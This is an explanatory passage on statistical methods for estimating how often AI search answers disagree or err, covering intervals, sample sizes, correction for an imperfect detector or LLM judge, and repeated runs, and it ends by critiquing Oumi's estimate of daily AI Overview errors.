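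A fifth denominator would be the pairs in which both answers contain a number. Hu and colleagues do not report how many of the 322 pairs meet this condition. If half did, the rate would be about 37%. This denominator would help explain the ranking of question forms, because it separates how often answers contain numbers from how often those numbers disagree. Quantities written in words, such as "a few weeks", would have to count as numbers.

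Repeated questions affect the denominator too. Some of the searches that Xu and colleagues collected appeared in the data more than once because they trended for several days. Counting each search once raised the share with an overview from 13.7% to 16.0%. Keeping the repeats is right for estimating what users see, because popular searches should count more, but removing them is better for estimating how a system handles distinct questions.

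### How precise is the rate, and how many questions are enough?

A 95% interval is a range calculated by a method that contains the true rate in 95% of repeated samples. For 60 mismatches in 322 pairs, the interval runs from about 15% to 23%. The rates for single question forms are much less certain. The audit had at most 66 pairs for "when" questions, so the interval around 57.4% is at least as wide as 45% to 69%.

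These intervals account only for chance in which questions were sampled, not for coders' mistakes or changes in Google since April 2025. They also treat every pair as independent, but the audit included 157 yes/no questions in three wordings each. Different wordings of the same question will often bring up the same pages, so the intervals should probably be somewhat wider.

To compare two groups of questions, researchers should choose the sample size in advance. Suppose they want to distinguish a mismatch rate of 20% from one of 30%. With the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the difference (80% power), the number of pairs per group is approximately:

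*n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²*

*n = 7.84 × (0.16 + 0.21) ÷ 0.01 ≈ 290*

Both answers appeared on about 21% of the audit's pages, so collecting 290 pairs would take roughly 1,360 searches per group, or 2,720 in total. Detecting smaller differences would take many more searches. Telling 20% from 25% would take about 1,090 pairs, or 5,100 searches, per group.

### Correcting for a detector's mistakes

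Software that flags mismatches makes two kinds of error, which two measures describe. Its sensitivity is the share of real mismatches that it flags, and its specificity is the share of other pairs that it leaves unflagged. If both are known, the true rate can be calculated from the observed one:

*true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)*

With a sensitivity of 0.85 and a specificity of 0.95, an observed rate of 20% corrects to 18.75%, but an observed rate of 6% corrects to only 1.25%. The table shows why, with an example of 10,000 pairs.

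| | Mismatches common | Mismatches rare |
|---|---|---|
| Observed rate | 20% | 6% |
| True rate | 18.75% | 1.25% |
| Real mismatches flagged | 1,594 | 106 |
| False alarms | 406 | 494 |
| Share of flags that are false | 20% | 82% |

In both cases, the detector wrongly flags 5% of the pairs without a mismatch. When mismatches are rare, nearly all pairs have none, so the false flags far outnumber the real mismatches.

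When mismatches are rare, a small error in the specificity estimate can also change the corrected rate substantially. If the specificity were 0.96 instead of 0.95, the observed 6% would be corrected to 2.5%, and at 0.94 it would be corrected to zero. With the original figures, an observed rate below 5% would give a negative corrected rate, which means that the specificity estimate is too low or that chance produced unusually few flags.

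This detector overestimates true rates below 25% and underestimates those above it, so question forms look more alike than they are. True rates of 20% and 30% would appear as 21% and 29%, and telling them apart would take about 455 pairs per group instead of 290.

The formula is well established. Rogan and Gladen published it in 1978, and medical researchers use it to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to language models that grade answers. They also give an interval that includes the uncertainty in the sensitivity and specificity, based on this variance:

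*variance = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − r)² × b(1 − b)/m₀ + r² × a(1 − a)/m₁] ÷ (a + b − 1)²*

Here *p* is the observed rate among *n* pairs, *r* is the corrected rate, *a* is the sensitivity and *b* is the specificity. People checked *m₁* real mismatches to estimate the sensitivity and *m₀* other pairs to estimate the specificity.

Suppose the software labels 2,000 pairs, and people estimate its sensitivity from 100 real mismatches and its specificity from 200 other pairs. The corrected rate of 18.75% then has a margin of error of about 4 percentage points. Treating sensitivity and specificity as exactly known would give a margin of only 2 points. For the corrected rate of 1.25%, the interval runs from zero to about 5%, so the study could not establish that there were any mismatches.

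Without the correction, a large study can report a narrow interval that misses the true rate. Lee and colleagues simulated 1,000 answers graded with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7. Intervals based on the raw rate almost never contained the true rate, except at a few values where the errors cancelled out. The corrected intervals, which used 200 answers labelled by people, contained the true rate about 95% of the time.

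### Which pairs should people check?

If people checked only flagged pairs, they would find false alarms but no missed mismatches. A sample from each group reveals both. Suppose the software flags 400 of 2,000 pairs, and people check 200 flagged and 200 unflagged ones. They confirm 160 of the flagged pairs (80%) and find 7 mismatches among the unflagged ones (3.5%). The estimated mismatch rate is:

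*(0.20 × 0.80) + (0.80 × 0.035) = 0.188, or 18.8%*

This calculation does not need the sensitivity, which is easy to get wrong with such a sample. The flagged sample represents 400 pairs and the unflagged one 1,600, so each count has to be scaled up before the two are combined. That gives about 320 flagged mismatches and 56 missed ones, for a sensitivity of 85%. Dividing the 160 flagged mismatches in the sample by the 167 that people found skips the scaling and gives 96%, which is too high.

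A related method is prediction-powered inference. People check a simple random sample of the pairs, and the researchers subtract the software's average error in that sample from the share of all pairs it flags. For example, suppose the software flags 20% of all pairs. If it flags 21% of the sample and people find mismatches in 19.5%, its average error is 1.5 percentage points, so the estimate is 18.5%.

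Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that prediction-powered inference gives more precise estimates than the older correction in large samples. Their proof assumes that people check a random sample of the same data. Lee and colleagues show that prediction-powered inference becomes biased when the true rate in the checked data differs from the rate in the rest, while the older correction does not.

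A study that checks a random sample of its own pairs should therefore use prediction-powered inference or the flagged-and-unflagged calculation. The older correction suits a study that must take the detector's error rates from another set of pairs, but only if the detector works equally well on both sets. For example, error rates measured on doses in milligrams may not apply to phrases such as "a couple of weeks".

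Sometimes it is better to use only human labels. Lee and colleagues calculate when the older correction is better than having people label a random sample, given the same amount of human work and unlimited software labels. If sensitivity and specificity are both 0.90, the correction is better only when the true rate is between about 17% and 83%. If both are 0.95, the range widens to between 6% and 94%. None of the seven language models they assessed this way was accurate enough for the correction to be better on Chatbot Arena, a collection of human preferences between chatbot answers, although GPT-4.1-mini was on an easier test.

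### When a language model does the labelling

A language model's labels also depend on how researchers word the prompt. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) divides the variation in such labels into parts due to the item, prompt wording, temperature, model and repeat run, and to combinations of these. Adding more pairs averages out the differences between items but not the effect of the prompt, which every pair shares. A study of 10,000 pairs with one prompt could therefore have a narrow interval around a rate that another reasonable prompt would have changed.

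To measure this effect, researchers can label some of the pairs with several differently worded prompts that all apply the same rule for what counts as a mismatch. "Do the ranges overlap?" and "Do the answers give different numbers?" apply different rules, so they would produce different rates.

A model's errors can also differ between groups of questions. If a model often misses quantities written in words, it will understate the rate for "how long" questions more than for questions about doses. Adding more questions of the same kind would not fix this. Researchers would have to check and correct each question form separately, which takes more human labels.

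The results of the human check may need weighting by how common each label is. The checker that Xu and colleagues used made only two mistakes in 100 sampled verdicts, but one of them was among the 20 "clear" verdicts, and "clear" was by far the most common label overall. After weighting, the checker's accuracy was 95.6%, which is an error rate of 4.4%, compared with 2% in the unweighted sample.

### Separating runs, systems and sources

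Two chatbots may give different doses because they are different systems, because they found different pages, or because either one can give a different answer when asked the same question again. Separating these causes requires comparisons that change one thing at a time.

| Cause | Comparison |
|---|---|
| Run | The same question to the same system, twice at the same time |
| Time | The same question to the same system, on different days |
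| Wording | Different wordings of one question to the same system |
| System | The same question to different systems |
| Sources | The same question and model, with different sets of saved pages |

Every comparison except the first also includes run-to-run variation. If a system's answers differ between runs 15% of the time and differ from another system's answers 25% of the time, the 25% cannot all be due to the difference between the systems.

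*Ask Again* (Busch-Geertsema, Selby and Vollmer, 2026) made this comparison with 60,000 AI search engine responses that listed items such as brands. Two answers to the same prompt named different first items 32% of the time. Answers varied more between engines than within one engine, and this gap was more than twice as large for open-ended prompts as for those with a determinate answer. The engines' search queries and the websites they cited left most of the disagreement unexplained. If the same is true of numbers, recording sources alone will not explain most mismatches.

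Changes over time are harder to separate from random variation. *Characterizing Web Search in The Age of Generative AI* (2025) repeated its searches after about two months. The links from the two rounds were only 18% similar for AI Overviews, compared with 45% for ordinary results, although the overviews still covered similar topics. But *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), a survey of research on AI search, describes a 45-day study of four engines in which sources differed about as much within 24 hours as from one day to the next. A single search on each of two dates therefore can't show that a system has changed, and the search needs to be repeated on each date.

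The 45-day study proposed seven or eight repeats per question, but it used a small set of Swiss searches and at most ten repeats. The survey recommends repeating until the interval is narrow enough for the decision. Busch-Geertsema and colleagues also found that the right number depends on the question. Seven or eight runs were enough to identify a clear favourite, but when two items were close, even 25 runs identified the leader only 60% of the time.

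### Why five runs are not five questions

Asking 300 questions five times gives 1,500 pairs of answers, but much less information than 1,500 different questions. If two systems disagree about a dose once, they will probably disagree about it again. The design effect measures how much this similarity increases the variance:

*design effect = 1 + (R − 1) × ρ*

*R* is the number of runs per question, and *ρ* is the correlation between runs of the same question. If *ρ* is 0, the runs are unrelated, and if it is 1, every run gives the same result.

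Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, estimated this correlation for programming problems. They gave 99 problems to 16 models, with two prompts and five runs each. For a typical model, *ρ* was 0.744, and about 80% of problems had the same result in all five runs. At that correlation, 1,500 pairs from 300 questions would have a design effect of about 4, so they would give only as much information as about 375 independent pairs. Ignoring this would make the interval about half as wide as it should be.

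That comparison assumes the aim is to generalise to new questions. If researchers care only about those 300 questions, the ordinary interval is too wide, because it treats lasting differences between the questions as chance. In the programming test, the interval was about half as wide as it should have been for new problems and about twice as wide as it should have been for the same problems.

Repeating each question more times cannot remove the uncertainty that comes from having too few questions. Zhou and colleagues calculated that even unlimited repeats would have narrowed the interval for new problems by only 14% for a typical model, and by 23% at most. They recommend two or three runs to measure the variation, then spending the rest of the budget on more questions. Repeated runs may be less correlated for numeric mismatches, since AI search can find different pages each time, so a new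 study should estimate its own correlation.

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, finds, however, that averaging over repeated runs can greatly improve a test that compares two models on the same questions. A hard question tends to lower both models' scores, so much of the effect of difficulty cancels out, and most of the remaining noise comes from the runs. On a test of 164 programming problems, the smallest difference detectable with a separate interval for each model was about 11 percentage points. Comparing the models question by question and averaging over several runs reduced this to between 2 and 4 points.

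Adding questions is therefore better than repeating them for estimating a single mismatch rate. Repeats are more useful for finding out which of two systems gives more mismatches, provided that both receive the same questions.

Different questions can also be related. Twenty questions about paracetamol may all lead to the same NHS page, and an error there would affect them all. The standard remedy is to calculate the interval from whole groups of related questions, for example by resampling topics instead of single answers. However, *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) warns that this method understates the uncertainty when there are few groups. A study of 2,000 questions about four medicines would have this problem, because it has only four groups. The paper also warns that tests of language models often draw on only 2 to 10 sources.

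### Oumi's analysis of AI Overviews

In April 2026, news reports said that AI Overviews were giving tens of millions of wrong answers an hour, based on an analysis by the AI company Oumi for The New York Times. The estimate counted errors rather than mismatches, but it shows the risk of applying a rate from one set of questions to all searches.

Oumi checked Google's AI Overviews with SimpleQA, OpenAI's test of short factual questions. According to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*, Oumi ran 4,326 searches in October, when Gemini 2 wrote the overviews, and again in February, after Google switched to Gemini 3. The share of correct overviews rose from 85% to 91%.

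For the February result, Oumi could assess overviews for only 1,609 of the 4,326 questions (37%), according to *Oumi’s Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* (Webb, 2026). If no overview appeared, the software waited a minute and tried again several times. It kept only overviews whose citations all pointed to specific passages it could find. Overviews that appear only on a later attempt, or that cite pages in other ways, may be more or less accurate than the rest.

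GPT-5 compared each overview with SimpleQA's reference answer, and a model made by Oumi checked every claim against the cited passages. Of the 1,609 overviews, 137 (8.5%) gave a wrong answer, 842 (52%) gave the right answer but included at least one unsupported claim, and 630 (39%) were right and fully supported. If sampling were the only source of error, the share of wrong answers would be between about 7% and 10%.

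Errors in grading could matter more. Roughly 3% of SimpleQA questions are faulty. If GPT-5 marked a correct overview wrong on each of them, about 48 of the 137 errors would be grading mistakes, and the error rate would fall from 8.5% to about 5.5%. Webb says that people checked small samples of both graders' work, but gives results only for the claim checker, on 25 overviews. Without error rates for GPT-5, readers cannot adjust the 8.5% for grading mistakes.

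The comparison between Gemini versions is even less certain. On the 158 questions that Oumi could assess in both rounds, the share of wrong answers fell from 11% to 6%, or from about 17 to about 9. Whether this improvement is statistically significant depends on how many answers changed in each direction, which Webb does not report. It would be significant if the newer model corrected 8 errors and made no new ones, but not if it corrected all 17 and made 9 new ones.

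Some reports of the results also changed the denominator. In Webb's breakdown of the 158 questions, overviews that were right but not fully supported rose from 37% to 56% of all overviews. Chandler (2026), in *Google’s AI Overviews Produce Hundreds of Millions of Inaccurate Answers Every Day*, gives the same two percentages as shares of the accurate answers, but those shares would be about 42% and 60%. Popular Science's *Study* describes nine out of ten summaries as both correct and reputably sourced, although Oumi found full support for only 39%.

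### From 9% of test questions to 616 million errors a day

Chandler sets out the calculation behind the daily total:

*5 trillion searches a year × 50% with an overview × 9% wrong = 225 billion a year*

The yearly total works out to about 616 million a day, or 26 million an hour. The New York Times article, as quoted in beSpacific's *How Accurate Are Google’s A.I. Overviews?*, also gives a figure in the tens of millions an hour.

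The arithmetic is right, but the 9% comes from difficult factual questions, while the 50% is an assumption about all Google searches. Many real searches are for a website or a shop and have no single correct answer. SimpleQA also counts every question once, whereas some real searches are made millions of times, so the true total would depend largely on Google's accuracy on those.

The table shows how much the total depends on the two percentages. The 3% error rate on real searches is invented, and the 15% is close to the share of trending searches for which Xu and colleagues found overviews.

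| Searches with an overview | Overviews that are wrong | Wrong overviews a day |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 9% | 616 million |
| 50% | 3% | 205 million |
| 15% | 9% | 185 million |
| 15% | 3% | 62 million |

Google spokesperson Ned Adriance said the study had "serious holes" and did not reflect what people search for. Google also objected to errors in SimpleQA and preferred its own version, which has fact-checked answers and about a quarter as many questions. Webb replied that Gemini models' scores on the two versions differ by no more than about 3 percentage points. A 3-point difference is small compared with 91% accuracy, but it could be a third of the 9% error rate used to calculate the daily total.

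The objection about unrealistic searches is stronger, but it doesn't show that overviews are more accurate on real searches. The true rate could be higher or lower than 9%. To estimate it, researchers would need a random sample of real searches, weighted by how often people make them. Google has the records to draw one.
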